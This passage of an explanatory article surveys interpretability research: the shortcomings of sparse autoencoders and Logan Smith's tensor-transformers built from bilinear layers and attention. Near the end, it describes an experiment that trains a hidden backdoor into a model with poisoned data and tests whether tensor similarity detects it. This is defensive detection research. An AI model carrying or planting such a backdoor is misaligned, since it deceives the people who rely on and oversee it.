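Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error had limited success. To test whether the encoder was choosing the wrong features from a good dictionary, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that chooses features for each activation step by step. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. They also used the outputs of autoencoders on earlier components to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B,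 which accounted for 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. These predictions could help someone tracing a circuit, but most of the error remains unexplained. They suggest not relying on sparsity alone, for example by adding a small dense channel beside the dictionary.

### Autoencoders on random transformers

The dark matter paper assumes that the features an autoencoder does find are worth having. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which first appeared in January 2025 under a less careful title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they used written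 descriptions to score the features, but they asked the scoring model only whether the marked tokens in a text were ones that activate the feature.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The method still gave low scores when there was nothing to find: they dropped close to chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual embedding. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer in the smallest models, which fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate a trained one-layer model from a random one.

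Some readers compared the result to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis detected activity in a dead salmon. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE...*, a LessWrong user asked how seriously to take it and doubted that so many talented people had gone astray. Smith replied that "maybe we did go astray", but not for the reasons in this paper. Autoencoders on random transformers still find features that respond to a single token, because the activations still encode the token's identity. These features are the easiest to score, since the description "activates on this token" is nearly always right. Smith pointed out that all three random-model features sampled in the paper's appendix were of this kind. A trained model also yields other kinds, such as a feature from Smith's first post that tracks a token's position in the text. He said a random transformer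 would not produce that feature, but did not report testing this. He noted that Anthropic had tried random weights in 2023 and could make little sense of any features beyond the single-token ones. Still, he called the paper a valid contribution because it extended the test to many layers and added new controls.

The current version of the paper supports most of this. Heap and colleagues measure how widely each feature's activity is spread across tokens. The spread increases with depth in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, while features in random models mostly stay tied to one or a few tokens. So the autoencoders found something different in trained models that the automated score did not detect.

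The board-game study also supports Smith's side. Its autoencoders scored 0.85 for chess reconstruction on the trained model and 0.01 on a random one. Heap and colleagues answer that games are unlike language. They argue that a word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own meaning, so text already has a sparse structure that a random network can pass along, while a useful chess concept need not be rare. This seems a fair reason not to apply the chess result directly to language. Smith's reply also does not rule out that some interpretable features in a trained model may describe the text rather than anything the model learned to compute.

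### Later evidence

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They used a trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. Smith's point about random transformers does not apply here, because the activations contain whatever the model learned. In one version the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values, in another they could move only a limited distance from those values, and in a third the encoder stayed random. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

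The loosest baseline is less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but each can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to its start. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have similarities near zero, so the baseline can still learn a lot. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against the features.

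Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. This is 32 features per dimension, compared with two in the early Conjecture experiments that Smith and Cunningham replicated. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but the best recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. They found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. An autoencoder can therefore have a fairly small error and still get most of the dictionary wrong, so the size of the dark matter is a poor guide to how many features are missing.

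Another result weakens the case for the method Smith used to count features in 2023, when he treated a direction found in two dictionaries as probably a real feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, had only 30% of their features in common. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the kind Smith used, were more consistent. A match between dictionaries may still be good evidence for a feature, but the low overlap makes it hard to believe that either dictionary lists exactly the features the model uses.

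Sparse autoencoders also have a mixed record in practice. In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind said in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that they were giving the method lower priority. They found that autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, a result cited by Dan Hendrycks, whom the LessWrong question *SAE vs. RepE* quotes. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that such failures involve concepts people already know how to look for, and that autoencoders are much better at finding concepts nobody had thought of. Logan Smith's work on the preference model is an example, since he found a penalty on web addresses without setting out to look for one.

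### Smith's doubts about the method

In his 2025 reply, Smith conceded that autoencoders have real faults and thought that a recent paper on the subject had missed some of them. He has himself raised the problem of feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. A passage about algebra should activate both, but the sparsity penalty favors folding the mathematics direction into the algebra feature and activating only that. The mathematics feature then looks interpretable but fails to activate on some passages it should cover. Smith blames the pressure for sparsity and has said he is unsure what measure should replace it.

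In the same reply, Smith said he was "really glad" that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had moved on to interpreting weights, and that he thought LessWrong readers had undervalued that work by a factor of three. Apollo's method, parameter decomposition, tries to split a network's weights into simple parts that add up to the original weights. If it succeeds, it leaves no remainder like the one Smith studied with Engels and Tegmark, and a single part can span several layers or dimensions.

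By March 2026, he acknowledged that researchers had found many ways to fix individual faults in sparse autoencoders, but he no longer expected any method descended from them to achieve ambitious mechanistic interpretability. He was more excited by tensor-transformers, which build the structure needed for analysis into the model from the start.

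## Tensor-transformers: language models built to be easier to analyse

Sparse autoencoders leave the MLP's nonlinearity in place. A member of Smith's team had blamed this nonlinearity for the failure to connect features between layers from the weights alone. Smith's current programme removes it by training language models whose layers do almost nothing except multiply and add. The hope is that researchers can then work out from the weights what a model would do on any input, including untested ones.

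### The bilinear layer

An ordinary MLP multiplies its input x by an encoder matrix E, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a decoder matrix D:

MLP(x) = D(ReLU(Ex))

Many current language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, use a variant named SwiGLU, which has two encoders, L and R:

SwiGLU(x) = D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying element by element, so (1, 2, 3) ⊙ (1, 2, 3) = (1, 4, 9), and swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. Removing swish gives the bilinear layer:

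Bilinear(x) = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

This small change fixes what each weight does. Suppose a ReLU neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and sets negative results to zero. Raising x₁ slightly changes the output if x₁ is larger than x₂ and does nothing if it is much smaller, so the effect of the weight on x₁ depends on the input. A bilinear unit that multiplies x₁ by x₂ does the same thing for every input. In general, each output yₖ of a bilinear layer is a fixed sum of products of pairs of inputs:

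yₖ = Σ Aₖᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, where Aₖᵢⱼ = Σ DₖₕLₕᵢRₕⱼ

The first sum runs over all pairs i and j, and the second over the hidden units h. The coefficients A describe the layer completely. They form a tensor, which in this case is a table of numbers like a matrix but with three indices instead of two.

Stacking bilinear layers keeps this property, because substituting one polynomial into another gives a polynomial. Two layers multiply inputs four at a time and three layers eight at a time, but one tensor still describes the whole stack. Smith allows only multiplicative nonlinearities because ReLU, swish and softmax are not polynomials, and a single tensor could not describe a stack that contained any of them.

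With 512 inputs and outputs, the full tensor for two layers would need 512⁵ coefficients, or about 35 trillion. Thomas Dooms explains in *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) that researchers therefore generally don't write such tensors out. Instead, they use a tensor network, which is a set of small tensors with rules for combining them. In this case, the small tensors are the layers' own weights.

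Smith did not originate this approach. Lee Sharkey, whose sparse autoencoder experiments he had replicated, wrote a technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability in 2023. Michael Pearce, Dooms, Sharkey and colleagues then showed how to read a single layer by splitting its coefficients for a chosen output into squares. For a unit that multiplies two inputs, the split is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

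so the unit weighs one direction in the input against another. In toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, they found readable structure in a small number of such directions, and they used it to detect overfitting and to design inputs that fool a model. In 2025 Dooms, Ward Gauderis and colleagues extended the analysis to stacks of bilinear layers. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) takes the idea back to autoencoders, looking for curved surfaces in a model's activations. Smith has said that his choice of layer is "really just building off Dooms et al."

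Another attraction for Smith is that doubling a bilinear layer's input quadruples its output without changing the output's direction, so everything inside works in the same proportions. This is exact for a plain stack of bilinear layers. In a transformer the residual stream also carries x forward unchanged, and doubling x then doubles one part of the result and quadruples another. One reader hoped the property would help with steering, in which researchers add a vector s to the activations to push a model towards some behaviour, but then noticed that adding a vector is not the same as rescaling. Smith replied that a bilinear layer is still easier to steer predictably, because the result separates into terms:

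Bilinear(x + s) = Bilinear(x) + D(Lx ⊙ Rs + Ls ⊙ Rx) + Bilinear(s)

The last term depends only on the weights and s, so researchers can compute it in advance, but the middle term also depends on the input. A ReLU layer's output can't be separated this way, because adding s can switch neurons on or off.

### Bilinear attention

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each token has a query and a key, and the model scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. If each row of x is one token, the scores are xQKᵀxᵀ, where Q and K are learned matrices. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which the model uses to mix information from the other tokens.

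Softmax uses exponentials and division, so Smith replaces it. The simplest polynomial version squares each score. He uses a slightly more flexible one, which trains two sets of queries and keys and multiplies their scores:

bilinear attention pattern = (xQ₁K₁ᵀxᵀ) ⊙ (xQ₂K₂ᵀxᵀ)

The resulting weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. If a pair of tokens scores 2 on one set and −3 on the other, its weight is −6.

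The residual stream only adds, so it already fits the tensor-network design, and Smith says RMSNorm, a common way of rescaling activations, can also count as a tensor network. The models in his performance test also normalised the queries and keys, and that small part of them was not a tensor network.

### How well the models perform

People who heard Smith describe the idea always asked whether such models were any good. He addressed that question in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026). He started from an older version of modded-nanoGPT, an open project for training small language models quickly, and trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each combined a SwiGLU or bilinear layer with softmax or bilinear attention. He compared how many batches of text each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

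The tensor version needed about 4% more batches. Swapping SwiGLU for a bilinear layer made almost no difference, so nearly all of the extra batches were due to the attention. The bilinear result agrees with a 2020 comparison by Noam Shazeer, in which the bilinear layer did well against gated alternatives.

At the size of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, the tensor versions did much worse. Smith didn't conclude from this that they improve with scale, because he thinks the developers of modded-nanoGPT had tuned its settings so closely to softmax attention at that size that the comparison was unfair. That is plausible, but it also means that nobody knows how the performance gap changes with size, and one training run per design at 500 million parameters isn't enough to find out.

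Counting batches also leaves out speed. Softmax attention ran much faster in Smith's tests because it had specially optimised code for graphics processors, and he assumed equal speed per step instead of writing his own. In theory, bilinear attention should need less computation for long texts. The product of two dot products of length d equals a single dot product of length d², so the model can add up the information from all the keys once and use the total for every query, without comparing each pair of tokens. For n tokens, the computation grows as n × d³ instead of n² × d, which is less when n is larger than d². With d = 128, a typical size, that happens at about 16,000 tokens (the post mistakenly says 1,600). At a million tokens, bilinear attention would need about a sixtieth of the computation, though probably more memory.

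The models with bilinear attention also had about 10% more parameters, because they used a second set of queries and keys. For a fairer comparison, Smith tried differential attention, a published design that was supposed to need fewer parameters or less training text, but it performed so badly that he suspected a bug or poor settings.

Bilinear attention is less expressive too. The table of attention weights has a rank, or number of independent rows, of at most d², while with softmax the rank can be as high as n. This limit only matters beyond the same 16,000 tokens, so on very long texts bilinear attention takes less compute but its patterns are less varied. At any length, though, the weights depend on the input in a more restricted way than with softmax.

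Smith estimates that the tensor version is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention, a range based on his judgement rather than a measurement. He ran all the experiments for about $500, with funding from Principles of Intelligence. He thinks better attention designs are likely but not urgent.

### Comparing whole models from their weights

If a model is one tensor, researchers can apply linear algebra to the whole model at once. In May 2026 Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, with Smith and Dooms as senior authors, used this to measure whether two models compute the same function. Their measure, tensor similarity, is a cosine similarity between the two models' tensors A and B:

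similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / √(⟨A, A⟩⟨B, B⟩)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ means multiplying each coefficient of A by the matching coefficient of B and adding up the results. Researchers otherwise have to compare outputs, which covers only the inputs they tested, or compare weight matrices directly, which can be badly misleading.

A layer that computes x₁ times x₂ can have L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1), so that L selects the first input and R the second. Swapping the two matrices gives L = (0, 1) and R = (1, 0). The function is the same, since x₁x₂ = x₂x₁, but the cosine similarity between the old and new L is 0, and the same is true for R. The raw tensors also differ, because one puts its coefficient on x₁x₂ and the other on x₂x₁. Tensor similarity first averages over the two orders, which gives both versions a coefficient of ½ in each place, so their similarity is 1.

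For deeper models, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid writing out the tensor by working up from the input one layer at a time. At each layer they keep a small matrix G that records how the units of the two models line up. If G′ is the matrix from the layer below, then

G = D_A[(L_A G′ L_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G′ R_Bᵀ) + (L_A G′ R_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G′ L_Bᵀ)]D_Bᵀ

Summing the diagonal of the last G gives ⟨A, B⟩, up to a constant that cancels in the similarity. In the swapped example, the first product inside the brackets is 0 and the second, which matches each model's L with the other's R, is 1.

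This method averages over orders only within each layer, because averaging over the whole stack would require writing out the tensor. A similarity of 1 still guarantees that the functions match up to a positive scale, but in a deep model identical functions can also get a low score. For example, one two-layer network might compute x₁x₂x₃x₄ as (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another as (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄). They compute the same function, but the method gives them a similarity of 0.

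Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also derive a stricter version, which weights the coefficients so that the score equals the similarity of the two models' outputs on normally distributed random inputs. For example, the functions x₁² and x₂² have no terms in common, so they score 0 on the basic measure, but they score ⅓ on the stricter one because neither is ever negative.

Real inputs don't follow a normal distribution, so the team trained tiny models to find the second-largest of four numbers drawn from nine different distributions. Tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the models' actual outputs for eight of the distributions, but only 0.61 for the ninth. In that distribution the last number was always −10, so it was almost never the answer, and many of the weights had no effect on the output. Language models may well have many weights like that for ordinary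 text, so this result could matter more than the other eight.

In the same experiment, the simplest bilinear models never got much above 50% accuracy on six of the nine distributions. These models give the same output for x and −x, because the two minus signs cancel. Adding a constant input or a residual connection removes this symmetry.

### What tensor similarity detected

The clearest test used photographs of house numbers. The team trained a one-layer model on the digits 0 to 4, added the others one at a time, then removed 9 from the training data and later restored it. Models often lose a skill when they are no longer trained on it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Tensor similarity showed that removing 9 moved the model back towards its state before it learned the digit, and that restoring 9 reversed this. Almost all of the change was in the part of the tensor for 9.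 Output comparisons and matrix cosine gave much weaker signals. The team could also track the first model's forgetting and relearning using the change in a separately trained model's weights as it learned 9.

In another experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used poisoned data to train a hidden backdoor into a model, then scored how well each measure separated the checkpoints before and after. Tensor similarity scored 0.24 overall and 0.43 for the affected class, while comparing outputs on clean data scored 0.09. Getting the 0.43 score requires knowing or finding out which class is affected.

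They also trained a model to add two numbers modulo 113. Networks often memorise the training examples for this task and only much later learn a rule that works on new ones. Tensor similarity divided the training into three phases: the untrained model, memorisation and the final solution.

The language model was small, with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLPs and about 2.9 million parameters. The team trained it on roughly 4 billion tokens and compared 101 checkpoints. The other measures mainly distinguished the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several sharp transitions later. The model was still getting better at predicting common short sequences of words during this period, which suggests that something real was changing, but the team did not work out what the transitions were. They could check the measure on the digits because they knew what had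 changed, but they had no such check for the language model. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method runs on a transformer than that the transitions mean anything.

### Reliable systems for narrow tasks

Smith doesn't expect the largest AI companies to switch to tensor-transformers, and he doubts that they would if the penalty were as high as 50%. He bases his case for them on what he calls task-AI, a system that does only one thing. People can use an opaque general model where mistakes do little harm, such as for writing mathematical proofs that a computer then checks. For banks, electric grids and medicine, he would like small models that engineers understand well enough to debug and to make strong guarantees about. A company might first train a large general model and then distil one of its abilities into a narrow, readable one.

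He argues that such a model could be ten times less efficient and still support a multi-billion-dollar industry. Medical imaging networks often have only 10 to 150 million parameters, so the extra computing would be affordable. There is some early interest from biology. A researcher at BiodynAI reports in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Intepretability of Biological AIs* training the largest tensor networks so far on single-cell data, and finding that they were more interpretable and performed better.

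Smith also thinks that regulators can demand a safer technology only once it exists. In 1987 the American College of Radiology offered voluntary accreditation for mammography. Half of the providers applied, and only half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992. Change came faster in 1982, after seven people died from poisoned Tylenol capsules. The US government was able to require tamper-evident packaging within two months because manufacturers already knew how to make it. These examples support his point about timing, but they don't show that an interpretable model would be reliable. In both cases, regulators could also easily check whether a company had complied.

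### Toy languages with known rules

To reach that goal, Smith proposed a project for Pivotal that would train tensor-transformers on invented languages. Researchers would build each language from patterns that language models are known to learn, such as bigrams, where a word depends on the word before it, and induction, where a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B the next time it sees A. Because the researchers would write the rules, they would know what a correct explanation of the model should contain, much as Karvonen and colleagues could use the rules of chess to check autoencoders.

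In the language Smith used for his first example, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. After training a two-layer model, he could see these statistics in the weights that connect input words to output words. The language also had four rules that skip over words, such as one where "beach" followed later by "big" leads to "at". Two of these were easy to see in the attention weights. A researcher who looked only for large positive weights would have missed the other two, which appeared as negative numbers. A negative attention weight multiplied by a negative output still makes the right word more likely.

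The plan is to build a language from known patterns, study how a model learns it, and use any new patterns found to build a harder one. Smith would like to study how models suppress or correct their own errors, and whether they must learn some patterns before others. He thinks language models could eventually automate the work. Interpretability is in a sense already a task with a checkable answer, which is to find a simple description that reproduces the model's behaviour. But Smith says the field does not yet know how to define simplicity, features or circuits. Until it does, an automated researcher could check whether a description reproduces the behaviour, but not whether it is simple.

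### Objections and Smith's replies

One objection is that most leading models are not multilinear. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that deployed models still use gated layers such as SwiGLU by default, so anyone who wants a bilinear layer has to train a new model. Smith replies that SwiGLU and the bilinear layer are similar enough that findings about one should often apply to the other. He expects bigger differences in attention, since softmax concentrates on fewer tokens. He also says that converting the leading models isn't his main goal.

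Other researchers think ordinary models may be readable as they are. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has extended parameter decomposition to full language models and says the approach works on any architecture. Nick Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers can already understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If either is right, researchers have much less reason to accept a new architecture. But Cammarata also found that ordinary architectural improvements made nearly all the neurons in one image model's last layer easy to interpret, with no change in its size or training data.

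Smith is "extremely pessimistic" about interpretability without tensor networks. He accepts that others can make progress, but not fast enough. He argues that tensor-transformers are the easier case, so anyone who can't explain a task there must be confused about something fundamental. This works as a test of whether a theory is ready, but it's a weaker reason for pessimism about everyone else, because a model that is easy to calculate with can still be hard to understand. Smith says that expanding a tensor-transformer into its polynomial terms would fail, since the number of terms grows exponentially. Superposition may also remain a problem. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes it as a main obstacle to reading weights directly, and multiplying two encoders doesn't obviously prevent it.

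Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues concede that they demonstrated tensor similarity more thoroughly for detecting changes than for tracing them to the responsible parts of a model. Smith agrees that the measure can show where two models differ but not yet what the difference is. One reader worried that most of the measured difference between two language models could come from how they behave on random strings. Smith called this "a feature (not a bug)", and added that researchers can weight the measure towards a dataset they care about. His reply makes sense for finding hidden behaviour, where the important inputs are the ones nobody thought to test. But the reader's worry seems right for judging whether two models are alike in ordinary use, and weighting by a dataset brings back some of the dependence on data that the method was meant to avoid.

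Smith himself raised the most serious difficulty in 2026, when he wrote that he could not yet interpret a tensor-transformer even the size of GPT-2 small, and so could not present the design as a safe alternative. He was finding a single language task "really hard" to reverse engineer, despite the design's mathematical advantages. Part of the trouble is choosing how to break up the tensor. A method from Dooms reduces the number of features in each layer, but nearly every feature then connects to nearly every feature in the next layer, which makes the later features hard to explain in terms of the earlier ones. Adding constraints to simplify the connections could make the models perform worse. Smith would still rather work on this than on larger training runs. In May 2026 he gave tensor networks a 40% chance of solving interpretability in full, though researchers had so far used them to explain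 only toy models.
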